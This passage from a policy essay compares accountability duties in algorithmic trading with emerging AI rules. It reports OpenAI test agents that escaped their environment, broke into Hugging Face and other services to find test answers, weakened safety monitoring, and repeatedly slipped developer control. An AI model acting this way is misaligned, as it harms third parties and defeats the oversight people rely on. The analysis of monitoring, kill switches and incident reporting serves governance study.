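The initial assessment mainly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not cover what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Later reviews had the same gap, and staff disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate controls or only to note that they existed. The written description of Knight's controls was so incomplete that reviewers spent much of their time correcting it before they could evaluate anything.

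In March 2012 Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" for complying with the rule, but the rule required him to certify that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake and that he had not noticed it. Eight senior employees had signed statements for him with a similar mistake. Apparently none of the nine had read the wording closely. This was symbolic compliance without bad faith, and another signature probably would not have helped.

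Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote real prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

Knight is an awkward case for the theory of deterrence because it already had about as strong an incentive as a firm can have. It bore its own trading losses, so in the deterrence formula attribution was certain and the "sanction" was $460 million before any regulator acted. Having a second technician check the installation would have been worth $460,000 a year even if it lowered the yearly probability of such a loss by only 0.1 percentage points. Nobody had thought of this precaution, so Knight never weighed it up.

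A duty to review is supposed to solve that problem, and the experience of chemical plants that had to write plans suggests that it can. Defenders of the duty could fairly say that Knight's reviews were poor and that the SEC's list of omissions seems to support written authority. In the SEC's view, a written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation could have averted the event, and so could a procedure for acting on the emails. The SEC's rule was also new, and no firm had yet been penalized for breaking it.

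Knight was the first firm charged under the SEC's market access rule. It agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to examine its controls, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The error had already cost it about 38 times as much as the penalty. The order is against the company alone, so neither the technician nor the chief executive became a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over.

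### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Ten years later, the rules were no longer new to any large firm. On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's final notice, the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for the value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

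A data feed happened to be down that morning, which hid the mistake. The screen normally calculated the value of the basket by multiplying the number of units by the index price. Without the feed, the system used a price of minus one, so the trader saw a value of minus 58 million, which was the expected number apart from the minus sign. Other boxes on the screen did show the true value.

At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that the system let traders override. A second window showed the remaining value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

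What happened next allows a rare comparison, because automatic controls and people had to deal with the same order on the same morning:

| Control | Who or what had to act | Value stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks, which a trader cannot override | Software | $248 billion |
| Warnings, which a trader can override | The trader | Nothing |
| Checks on entry to the trading algorithm | Software | $7 billion |
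| Real-time monitoring | Two teams | Nothing |
| Suspension of orders during trading | Software | $163 billion |
| Cancellation at 09:10:30 | The trader | Most of the last $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the order ended, about 24 times what the trader had intended. A leading European share index fell just over 4% within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million.

Both monitoring teams had the job that the AI Act gives to an overseer. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the warnings appeared. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not pass them on. Its staff were busy phoning around the bank and reading the newswires to find out why the market was falling. The second team's system filtered out nearly all the alerts. The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes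 after the trader cancelled the order, got no answer, and tried again four hours later.

The trader found the mistake by accident. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's notice, the trader had opened a risk report to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly, and saw a large and growing short position where there should have been a long one.

This last stop, made by a human, was useful because the algorithm was selling the basket in slices over the whole day, so a cancellation after 14 minutes still came early. People can usefully stop fast software when it is executing an order slowly. If Citigroup's program had traded as fast as Knight's router, the trader might have found the error too late to cancel much of the order.

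### Years of warnings about the controls

A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented all of this. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the London desk had only a warning at $100 million. That warning went off, but because the data feed had failed, it showed only that the system could not find the value, and it appeared at the bottom of the list of 711.

Other controls existed but had the wrong settings. The hard block on a single share order was set at $2 billion. Another control suspended trading in a share after its price moved by a set percentage. That threshold was raised from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years.

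Citigroup had most of what defenders of oversight duties ask for. It had designated monitors, written policies, automatic records, internal auditors and a regulator that inspected it every year. The notice from the Prudential Regulation Authority is largely a history of how these people identified the weakness and wrote it down:

- In August 2020 the bank's internal auditors reported that nobody in its European business checked whether traders were right to override warnings, including in the system that the trader later used. They warned that erroneous orders might get through and disrupt the market.
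- In the same month the PRA wrote to firms about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades. Citigroup assessed itself against the letter, found weaknesses on all 11 points and listed 59 things to do.
- Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders changed the maximum size in a quoting system about 985 times without the approval that the bank's policy required. They did not know that they needed it.
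- In May 2021 a software bug switched off several controls, and the bank sent one exchange about 600 orders a second. The exchange noticed before the bank did. By the time an IT team stopped the program, it had generated 1,066,493 orders, which at that rate would have taken about half an hour.

According to the PRA, the bank fixed a significant majority of the problems that its auditors and compliance staff had raised during those four years, and it kept the regulator informed. But it did not fix the basket limit in time.

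After the accident, the bank cut the limit on single orders to $250 million on 5 May, restored the 5% price control on 6 May and added a hard block on baskets, at $4 billion, on 13 May. It had gone nine years without this block in London after installing it in New York, but added it eleven days after the accident, so cost is very unlikely to have been the obstacle.

Two years later, the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, about £61.6 million in total. Each regulator had taken off 30% because Citigroup settled. Unlike Knight's penalty, the combined fine was more than the firm had lost on the trades. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator. Both notices are addressed to the company, although the PRA had expected a senior manager to be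 accountable for algorithmic trading since 2018.

### Evidence from the wider market

Statistical studies can show what the rules do in an ordinary year, which two failures cannot. The best one concerns the last part of Rule 15c3-5, which from November 2011 obliged brokers to check customers' orders against credit and capital limits before sending them on. *Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) found that the checks slowed orders and drove some of the most speed-dependent strategies out of the market.

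This helped the traders who post prices at which others can buy and sell. A very fast trader can profit at their expense by trading at a posted price that has just gone out of date. With the fastest strategies gone, the traders who post prices had more time to update them and lost less in this way. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that competition passed the whole benefit on to other investors as lower trading costs.

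A duty to install automatic checks therefore changed behaviour across a whole market without making trading more expensive. But the study measures trading costs, so it does not show whether erroneous orders became rarer. Other parts of the rule had bound brokers since July, so the effects in November probably came more from the checks themselves than from anyone's sense of responsibility.

In Britain, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate automatic pre-trade checks on orders, but they met the duties that concern people less consistently. Most firms kept a complete inventory of their algorithms, but some inventories did not name the people allowed to operate them. In some cases it was unclear who owned the controls, and some compliance staff understood the controls too poorly to challenge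 anyone. Some firms' yearly self-assessments left out parts of the regulation.

The self-assessments had still improved since the FCA's previous review in 2018, and most firms understood better what the rules required. Where the FCA was not satisfied, it could ask for a formal attestation that the firm would make progress, and its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) discloses that it asked two firms for one. Ten firms is a small sample, and better self-assessments may show only that firms have learned what a good one looks like. Knight's experience is a reason to ask whether the firms also found and fixed more faults.

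Comparing how often large errors occurred before and after each rule would settle much of this argument, but there appears to be no public count. The SEC's 2010 statement that trading errors happened "with some regularity" doesn't give a rate. The PRA's notice describes four incidents at Citigroup between May 2018 and May 2022, with losses ranging from trivial to $48 million, but the record of one firm that regulators singled out for punishment is weak evidence about other firms. Nobody can therefore say whether errors have become rarer since 2011, or which duty was responsible if they have.

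Fines at least leave a public record. Bashur and Eckert (2021), in *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity*, put the total under Rule 15c3-5 at about $80 million in the rule's first ten years. That is a modest threat when spread over all the brokers in the American market, and Knight lost almost six times as much in one morning.

### Separating limits from responsibility

Automatic limits have a better record than human monitoring. At Citigroup, they stopped $418 billion out of $444 billion, and the staff assigned to monitor trading did not stop any. At Knight, staff noticed the problem immediately but made it worse. The FCA found adequate limits even at firms that could not clearly say who was responsible for them.

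Responsibility still matters because somebody has to choose each limit. Somebody at Citigroup decided to allow single share orders of up to $2 billion, and somebody raised the price control from 5% to 15% and did not return to it. Limits that suit the market on the day of an inspection go out of date, and software does not usually detect this. This is why SS5/18 calls for an inventory that lists each control's owner and current setting. An owner who had to confirm the price control every quarter would have had about eight chances to return it to 5%.

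Responsibility therefore seems to matter mainly through the limits people set weeks or months before an accident, as defenders of oversight duties always said it would. But neither firm's history shows it working at that stage. The responsible people at Knight reviewed the existing controls but did not notice that others were missing. Those at Citigroup found the weakness but did not fix it in time. Accidents that a conscientious owner prevented would leave no enforcement notice, so the public record is bound to understate how well responsibility works.

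This difference matters to legislators because it affects how much supervision a rule needs. An inspector can check compliance with a rule to block any order above a limit by sending a test order and seeing what happens. A rule that requires firms to review their controls every year produces a document whose quality the inspector has to judge, so it needs much more supervision to be worthwhile.

### Where AI agents differ

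Some of this carries over to AI directly. The recruitment agent could have an automatic throttle like the European one. The agent would shut off after, say, 200 rejections in a row or a rejection rate far above normal, and a named person at the employer would have to look at the cases before turning it back on. At ten applications a second, 200 rejections take 20 seconds. Because the agent would then be off, the overseer could be five minutes late without any more applicants being harmed.

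Trading suits automatic limits unusually well because every order has a price and a size, so a simple numerical check can block a $444 billion order. Hiring is harder because a wrongful rejection looks just like a justified one. A throttle on rejections would catch a broken date field that turned away everybody, but would miss a fault that turned away one good candidate in twenty. Limits are harder still to set for an agent that writes emails or edits software, since a single message or edit can do the damage and has no obvious quantity to cap.

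Trades also pass through a few exchanges, which have their own stop powers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires trading venues to have mechanisms for managing volatility and rules on suspending a member's access and cancelling orders and completed transactions. In May 2021 an exchange spotted Citigroup's runaway program. Job applications don't pass through a shared venue like this, and no outside body sees an employer's rejections as they happen or could annul them.

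The firms also differ. Brokers need a licence and must hold capital, so they have something to lose. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page from the American brokers' self-regulatory body, points to a requirement that people who design or significantly change trading algorithms register with FINRA. By contrast, anyone may design a recruitment agent, and a start-up that sells one may have almost no assets for a court to seize.

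Citigroup was also supervised more closely than a provider of recruitment software will be. The PRA gave the bank written feedback every year, and after the accident it ordered an outside expert to review the bank's controls. The software provider will mostly assess itself. If several years of close supervision did not get a basket limit installed in London, a yearly self-assessment that nobody reads seems unlikely to get a control placed on a date field.

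Liability, however, can add much more incentive to prevent mistakes in recruitment than in trading. Knight and Citigroup paid for their own mistakes, so they had good reason to prevent them even without regulation, and legal responsibility could add only a little. When the recruitment agent fails, the loss falls on 3,000 strangers, and the employer may not even notice. Without a legal duty, the employer has hardly any financial reason to prevent such failures.

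## How AI developers and deployers have behaved under accountability duties

Brokers have worked under automatic trading controls since 2011, but AI developers have had comparable duties for less than a year. The direct evidence on developers is therefore limited to a few disclosures, some allegations and one lawsuit, and it is hard to interpret. A company that reports an accident may be obeying a law, answering journalists, reassuring customers or doing what its own staff think is right. The best available check is to compare what the company did with what the law required at the time.

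### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that sets out how they assess and reduce risks (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The law leaves the content of the framework largely to the developer.

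The law also covers unreleased models. According to the law firm O'Melveny, large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessment of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review. The statute, as published on Counsel Stack, requires the Office to review developers' reports but lets it choose whether to review reports from the public.

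SB 53 requires little compared with the four elements of the defence. It calls for written procedures but not automatic logs. An incident report must give the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies, but need not identify a responsible manager. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, and victims cannot sue under the law. A company that cared only about this fine would spend at most $1 million to avoid a violation, even if it were certain to be caught. The proposed federal AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $20 million a day.

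The American advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer and colleagues are more favourable, seeing SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws while companies design their own precautions and officials check the results. But they also want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

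Outsiders can't yet judge how many reports the Office of Emergency Services receives, because it does not publish individual reports and its first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published by the European Commission in July 2025, goes further in assigning responsibility. Developers sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's separate duties for such models. For the most powerful models, the code asks them to divide responsibility for risk. An executive, such as the head of research, owns the risk, and a chief risk officer or someone similar monitors it. A board committee oversees both, and internal or external auditors check that the arrangement works. This resembles the map of responsibilities in a British bank, except that no regulator approves the people on it and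 any fine falls on the company.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet a requirement of SB 53. OpenAI committed to assess each new model for four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU code names the same four, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. For each danger, OpenAI said it would put the model in one of three risk tiers and take the precautions set for that tier.

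OpenAI then released GPT-5.6, as a preview in June and fully in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. It published no tier for any of them, according to the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that accuses the company of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was "confident" it complied. It had tested the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra's hacking ability "critical", the highest level. But the Midas Project points out that the older policy includes no assessment of loss of control.

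If the watchdog is right, the law led OpenAI to write a second framework, but the people who release models kept using the first. That would be an almost textbook case of symbolic compliance. OpenAI may also have assigned the tiers without publishing them, and a court might decide that SB 53 allows this.

Still, the duty to publish helped, because nobody outside the company could have noticed a missing tier without a document that promised one. But requiring developers to follow their own rules also gives them a reason to write vague ones, which carry less risk. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had been specific.

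The group had already accused OpenAI in February over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputed the accusation. The group argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before releasing the model. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The Attorney General's office replied that it was committed to enforcing state laws. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a fine under SB 53.

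### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well some of its models could hack, after deliberately weakening the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. The models escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers.

According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents submitted a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how Hugging Face processes data. This let them run their own code, gain wider permissions and move through the company's internal systems. The early dates below come from *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

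| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July | The models break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it; it also informs the police |
| 21 July | OpenAI confirms that the models were its own |
| Late July | OpenAI says the models broke into four accounts on four services |
| August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
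| Late September | California's Attorney General subpoenas OpenAI |
| 16 November | The Attorney General announces a lawsuit |

The attack tests the argument about reaction time. Hundreds of agents took part, so nobody could have approved each step, but the attack lasted about two and a half days, long enough for an overseer who knew about it to stop most of it. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* recounts OpenAI's position that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack. OpenAI therefore had full power to stop its models but did not know until then that it needed to.

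In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reports that it detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, an average of about five a minute over the whole attack. The records showed how the intruder had moved, but Hugging Face needed OpenAI's confirmation to identify the model and its owner. Even a very detailed log kept by the victim can evidently fail to show who was behind an attack, so the earlier proposal for identifiers that run through both companies' records deserves attention.

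### Did a duty cause the disclosure?

SB 53 probably does not explain why OpenAI came forward. As enacted, it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers models that deceive their developer to undermine its controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, but lawyers could argue about whether the attack qualified. Even if it did, the law would have required a report to a state office, not the public statement that OpenAI made.

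Publicity explains the timing of OpenAI's disclosure at least as well. Hugging Face had already described the attack publicly and reported it to the police, so OpenAI risked being identified by someone else. Three days after OpenAI spoke, people in the industry were pressing it to disclose more, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. By 29 July, OpenAI had updated its account to include the four services, according to Fortune (2026), and the technology company Modal Labs had said that OpenAI's agent had entered its systems too. The prospect of a lawsuit under ordinary law may also have encouraged OpenAI to disclose, though it could equally have been a reason to say less.

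An OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, in June, but nobody told the Australian government until September, according to the Australian magazine *Information Age*. In another case, where the victim, unlike in the Medicare breach, had noticed the attack and published it, OpenAI confirmed its role within five days. The Medicare delay of about three months came from poor monitoring if OpenAI did not know about the breach in June, or from a decision not to tell if it did. A duty to report quickly after discovery would help only if OpenAI knew.

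The Australian prime minister called the breach "completely unacceptable", although its direct effects were minor, and his government began to plan stricter rules for AI. The company, not an overseer or a manager, had to answer publicly. The California lawsuit likewise names organizations, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. It also lists a hundred unnamed defendants, which lets the plaintiffs add others later.

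By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, *Fortune* reported. According to the California Department of Justice, the company has since admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts may rest on different definitions, and many of the 80 episodes may have been harmless. But an official who could question the company obtained a figure four times as large as the one it had volunteered. This is some of the best evidence in the episode for accountability in Bovens's sense, in which a forum can question the actor.

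California alleges that its questioning of OpenAI has made little progress. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced the demand for records at the end of September. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* covered it alongside reports of a federal inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has yet tested this allegation, but if it is accurate, the records exist and the state cannot read them.

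The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition statute and a public nuisance provision, both far older than SB 53. Much of the state's argument is that the attack, which OpenAI called "unprecedented", was "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known flaws. In the deterrence formula, the two sides disagree about d, how much a precaution would have lowered the risk. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already left the test environment. Logs from those weeks could show whether it did.

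### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists remedies that include better monitoring and alerts, automatic checks of the reasoning models write as they work, more training to make models behave as intended, and a central incident-response process. These are sensible precautions, and most address the failure to notice. But they came after the accident, as did Uber's second employee and Citigroup's basket limit. OpenAI already knew that its models could hack, but neither SB 53 nor its exposure to lawsuits had led it to install enough monitoring before July.

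Adding more monitoring does not ensure that the monitoring itself is overseen. CyberScoop reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Congress that many developers mainly use other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or rely on written instructions to restrain them. In October, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

OpenAI's position on regulation also changed. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed the law it now wanted to expand. Chen (2026) quotes its request that the framework "be amended to expand safeguards" in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A company in this position may ask for stricter rules because it has learned something, wants to look responsible, or expects the rules to bind its competitors too.

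In September, OpenAI made the decision that comes closest to what defenders of oversight duties hope for. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The test results served as records, a named executive, safety chief Saachi Jain, explained the decision, and the company accepted a delay before any customer was harmed. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

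No known law required OpenAI to hold the model back. SB 53 may have contributed to the decision, because a developer that ignores its own published standards can break the law. But OpenAI made the decision two months after a notorious accident, when the Attorney General was already investigating and business customers were presumably nervous. Any of these, or the staff's own judgement that the model was unsafe, would have been reason enough. The case shows that a developer will sometimes give up a release date because of a test result, but it can't establish that a legal duty persuaded OpenAI to do so.

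### New York City's hiring law

Deployers have been under one such duty for longer, since New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law applies to employers that use automated tools to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions. They must have an independent auditor check the tool every year for bias by race and sex, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants. The law would cover the recruitment agent in the running example if the agent screened people for jobs in the city.

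To test compliance for *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents at 391 employers, as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports, fewer than one for every twenty employers, and 13 notices to applicants.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may have used no automated tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition, which depends on how much weight the tool's output carries in the final decision. An employer can therefore conclude that it needs no audit if its recruiter has, or appears to have, a real say. Outsiders cannot tell these employers from those that ignored the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Under this law, as under the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, involving a human in the decision can remove the duty to account for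 the automated tool.

Nearly all the published audits also reported ratios above 0.8. The ratio compares a tool's selection rate for one group with its rate for the most favoured group, and American employment lawyers often treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have decided that the rules did not cover them, since publishing a bad ratio could invite a discrimination claim. Arlen described this problem, in which a firm's own monitoring produces evidence against it.

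In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department also relied on complaints, but most of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. If the department catches one violation in 17, the maximum penalty of $1,500 for a day's violation has an expected cost of about $90, which is unlikely to persuade anyone to pay for an audit.

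New York specifies what an audit must contain, but employers in practice judge for themselves whether they need one, and most published nothing. California requires certain developers to have a framework but lets them write it, and OpenAI may not have followed the one it published. A stronger law would have to specify both who must comply and what the audit or framework must contain, and make someone responsible for checking compliance.

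### California's order and the November recommendations

California is now trying to add independent checks. On 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which requires a state agency to recommend changes to the law by mid-November and to publish criteria by May 2027 for certifying independent organisations that will assess AI models. The order imposes no new duty on developers. It requires the agency to consider a kill switch for the most advanced models, with these verifiers continually testing whether it works. The agency must also consider placing verifiers inside the laboratories, having them check companies' safety frameworks, and widening the definition of a reportable incident to include the recent losses of control. This last proposal supports the view that SB 53 had not clearly covered those incidents.

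The agency's recommendations came out two months later. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them, and Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds details. Some of the proposals would limit or stop a system, and others would require the developer to explain itself.

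| Proposal | Brake or accountability? | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| The state may order an emergency shutdown | Brake | Officials learn of the danger and the company refuses to act |
| Developers must demonstrate that they can shut their models down | Brake, with a test that creates accountability | Nothing |
| The state may cap the use of AI to build better AI | Brake | Officials decide that the practice is too dangerous |
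| Developers must disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development | Accountability | Nothing |
| Developers must report critical incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days | Accountability, which may lead to a shutdown | The developer discovers the incident |
| The state licenses auditors and may assign their work | Accountability | Nothing |
| Whistleblower protection covers contractors and former employees | Accountability | Somebody inside notices a problem |

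The state's shutdown power is suited to emergencies that unfold slowly. Like California's order against Waymo's freeway driving, it would prevent later harm once officials knew about a problem. It would not have interrupted the attack on Hugging Face, because neither OpenAI nor the state knew that OpenAI's models were responsible until after it ended. A shorter reporting deadline has the same limit, because the time is counted from when the developer discovers an incident. A company that monitors badly can comply with a 48-hour rule and still report an attack weeks after it happened.

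Verifiers could do more if they are independent. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of AI processing, two-fifths of the largest fine for a single violation of SB 53. OpenAI paid for the credits, and a small nonprofit could hardly have afforded the inquiry alone. A METR employee told a state senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with companies so that the companies will keep working with them. This dependence is the reason for the proposal to have state officials assign evaluations instead of letting developers choose their auditors.

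The recommendations need legislation, and lawmakers can introduce bills from 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with lawmakers on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". The governor's summary includes neither higher fines nor a named manager accountable for a model, so two of the four elements would stay weak unless the legislature adds both provisions.

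The bills will also have to define a working kill switch. Engineers could show that the mechanism works by shutting a model down on request, but OpenAI could probably have passed that test on the morning of 11 July. A verifier could instead let a harmless agent out of the test environment unannounced and time how long the company takes to notice.
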